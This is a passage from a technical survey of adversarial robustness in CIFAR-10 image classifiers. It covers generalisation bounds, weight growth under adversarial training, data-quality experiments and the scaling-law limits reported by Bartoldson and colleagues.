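(B + δ)·M₁·M₂·…·M_H·√(P·ln H/n) / γ,

where B is the largest size of an input and Mⱼ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer j. For ℓ∞ attacks, there is another factor of √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

### How far these bounds are from useful values

The reported bounds on the complexity exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10, although the complexity itself is never more than ½. The bounds fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so reducing one from 10⁹ to ½ would take 4 × 10¹⁸ times as many images, even if the weights did not grow.

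A direct calculation from the constants in the theorem shows that smaller weights would not help enough. The size of a network's output is at most the size of its input times M₁·…·M_H, so γ can be at most √2 times this amount if any training point is to reach the margin. Substituting this into the bound gives at least

34·√(P·ln(3H)/n).

For n = 50,000, this is below ½ only if P is less than about 11. Any fully connected network that uses all the values in a CIFAR-10 image has at least 3,072 weights. The theorem therefore gives no information about such networks on this data set, however small their weights are.

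A better bound for the same class could not be very small either, because the class includes the trained network itself. A robust generalisation gap can be turned into a lower bound on complexity, as *Does Order Matter* shows for squared loss. The VGG-19 network of Xiao and colleagues had a robust test error of 58.92%, and they chose γ so that 5% of its training pictures had a smaller margin under attack. At 95% confidence, the complexity of a class containing this network is at least about 0.26. The true value lies between 0.26 and 0.5, and a guarantee for every network in the class cannot be much better than this network's result.

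Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order (B + δ)·M₁·…·M_H/√n for some activation function and data set. This bound has no factor for the number of weights, so a sharper analysis might reduce the dependence on P.

### Larger weights after adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They compared M₁·…·M_H/γ between ordinary and adversarial training and found larger values after adversarial training throughout. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the errors in per cent were:

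| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 10.45 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 26.34 | 0.02 | 58.92 |

The paper attributes the rise in clean test error, from 10.45% to 26.34%, to the larger weights. It attributes the further rise under attack, to 58.92%, to the factors that appear in the adversarial bound but not in the ordinary one, particularly the dependence on δ.

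The second explanation is weak. If colour values run from 0 to 1, replacing B by B + δ raises the bound by only about 3%. Most of the difference between the two bounds comes from the factor for network width. That factor appears because Xiao and colleagues use a different method of proof from the one used for the ordinary bound, not because of the attack.

Experiments give some support to the link with weight size. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced their size and narrowed the gap, but the networks also fit the training data less well, and training failed completely at the strongest penalty, 10⁻². Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images. This idea resembles the law of robustness, under which a network that is too small must become steep to fit noisy labels. Both imply that robust overfitting should decrease if the training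 data contains fewer examples that are hard to fit.

### Removing low-quality and hard examples

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) tests this by removing training examples either at random or starting with the lowest quality. Random removal is the control, because it reduces the amount of data without changing the mix of quality. Training on the better half of the examples produced almost no robust overfitting, and the overfitting was more severe when fewer low-quality examples were removed.

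The paper measures overfitting as the drop in robust accuracy from the best point of training to the end. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean a lower error, since removing examples can also raise the error at the best point. Low quality is also broader than label noise, because an unclear or unusual example can still have the right label. The experiment therefore changes more than the confidence margin ζ in Shi and colleagues' theorem.

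Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank examples by difficulty, measured as their average loss during training. They find that methods that reduce robust overfitting give the hardest examples less influence, for instance by using weaker perturbations, easier targets or smaller weights. They also find that emphasising hard examples does not achieve true robustness.

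Liu and colleagues support this with a version of the law of robustness for adversarial training. If labels are noisy and the squared training loss under attack is small enough, the network's Lipschitz constant must exceed a bound that increases with the label noise and δ, and as the training loss falls. This agrees with the observation that overfitting worsens late in training. However, a large Lipschitz constant does not by itself cause a large robust test error.

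The experiments agree with the theory that worse data lead to worse robust generalisation, but the known formulas do not explain the size of the effect. On CIFAR-10, the neighbourhoods of memorised labels should add almost nothing to the robust test error. Low-quality examples must therefore affect the network's output far from their own positions. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* conjectures that learning these examples makes the network forget robust features it learned earlier. This conjecture fits the pattern better than isolated boxes do.

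### Doubling the perturbation radius

Fu and Wang's experiments include a direct comparison of two radii. In every experiment, they drew 12,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random. They used the same architectures at δ = 4/255 and δ = 8/255 and attacked the networks with PGD. Converted from their accuracies, the robust test errors in per cent are:

| Network | Method | δ = 4/255 | δ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
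| Fully connected, 3 layers | Adversarial training | 69.36 | 73.07 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | Adversarial training | 71.30 | 78.95 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | Adversarial training | 81.71 | 87.38 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers, infinite width | No adversarial training | 90.07 | 97.19 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers, infinite width | Adv-NTK | 72.65 | 76.55 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers, infinite width | Adv-NTK | 70.69 | 73.21 |

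Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%. The finite networks with ten layers did no better than this at either radius, so they show nothing about the effect of δ.

Doubling the radius δ raised the error in every row, by between 2.5 and 7.7 percentage points. Part of this increase comes from the test alone, because the robust error of a fixed network never falls as δ grows. For the network without adversarial training, δ affects only the test, so its increase of 7.1 points shows roughly how large this part can be. In the other rows, the training radius also changed, so training could adapt the network to the larger perturbations.

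The direction agrees with every theory of robust learning discussed so far, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. The theories differ enormously in the size of the change they predict, and neither of the following two formulas predicts a rise of a few percentage points. In Shi and colleagues' bounds, doubling δ multiplies the error from memorised labels by 2^3072, or about 10^925, although the resulting error is still far too small to notice. The same doubling raises Kim and colleagues' lower bound on first-layer width by a factor of four, from 65 to 259 units for the separation measured on CIFAR-10.

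The comparison also covers only test error. Without the robust training errors at both radii, it is unclear whether a larger radius makes the training set harder to fit or makes the fitted network generalise worse.

### Larger networks and more data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size, data size and data quality together. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. Generative models produced the pictures at seven levels of quality. The study measures quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the synthetic pictures resemble real ones more closely. The FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

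They then fitted the test loss with the formula

loss = A/P^a + B/N^b + E,

where N is the number of training pictures. The values of B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduce the second, but E remains however large both become. The loss here is that of TRADES, which combines clean and robust performance.

More realistic generated images lowered the loss at every level of computation and changed the best way to divide computation between network size and data. With a fairly poor generator, ten times as much computation is best used on a network about 5.4 times as large and a data set 1.9 times as large. With one of the best generators, the factors are 3.6 and 2.7, so extra data help more when they are realistic. As in the removal experiments, quality here does not mean low label noise, but it has an effect in the same direction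 as low label noise.

Their best network classified 74% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, so its robust test error was about 26%. This was three percentage points better than the previous record, and it took 300 million synthetic pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It was the best result in 2024 but may have been beaten since. The error is far below the lowest that Rice and colleagues' network reached, which was 43.2% under a weaker attack.

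This improvement shows that CIFAR-10 is easier to learn robustly than the worst-case data in the theory. On the hyperplane data of Li and colleagues, 300 million examples would still leave an average robust test error of almost 50% with only two classes, because nearly every test position would be new. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the robust error fell to 26%. Natural images must therefore have structure that networks of ordinary size can learn and use under attack.

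More data also helped here, whereas several theorems imply the opposite for networks that fit noise. Peng and Yang's exact fits become less robust as n grows, and in the law of robustness, the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit grows in proportion to n. For 100 million pictures, nd is about 3 × 10¹¹, roughly a thousand times the number of parameters in the largest network in the scaling experiments. But these networks were trained on almost every picture only once, which gave them little chance to memorise it. The theorems apply to networks that have fitted the noise, and a large supply of new pictures lets training avoid fitting it.

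### The predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors common in 2024. This estimate extrapolates the fitted curve over nine powers of ten, and better architectures or algorithms, which the authors consider necessary, could change it.

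Bartoldson and colleagues also ran a small study in which people classified about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. The attack had changed the rest so much that people no longer agreed with the original label. A picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like one. They call such pictures invalid and argue that benchmarks should exclude them.

This is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because they compared natural pictures with one another. Those distances are more than three times the 16/255 needed to keep the neighbourhoods of two classes apart, but an attacked picture of a horse can look like a deer to a person even if no natural picture of a deer lies within 8/255 of it. A classifier that gave the attacked picture the label of the nearest natural class would still label it "horse", which is correct under the benchmark.

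Classifiers could therefore exceed human accuracy on this test. If the measured separation holds for whole classes, some classifier has a robust test error of at most about 6%, below the 10% error of the human participants, which is also where the scaling curve levels off. Part of that classifier's score would come from matching labels that people reject.
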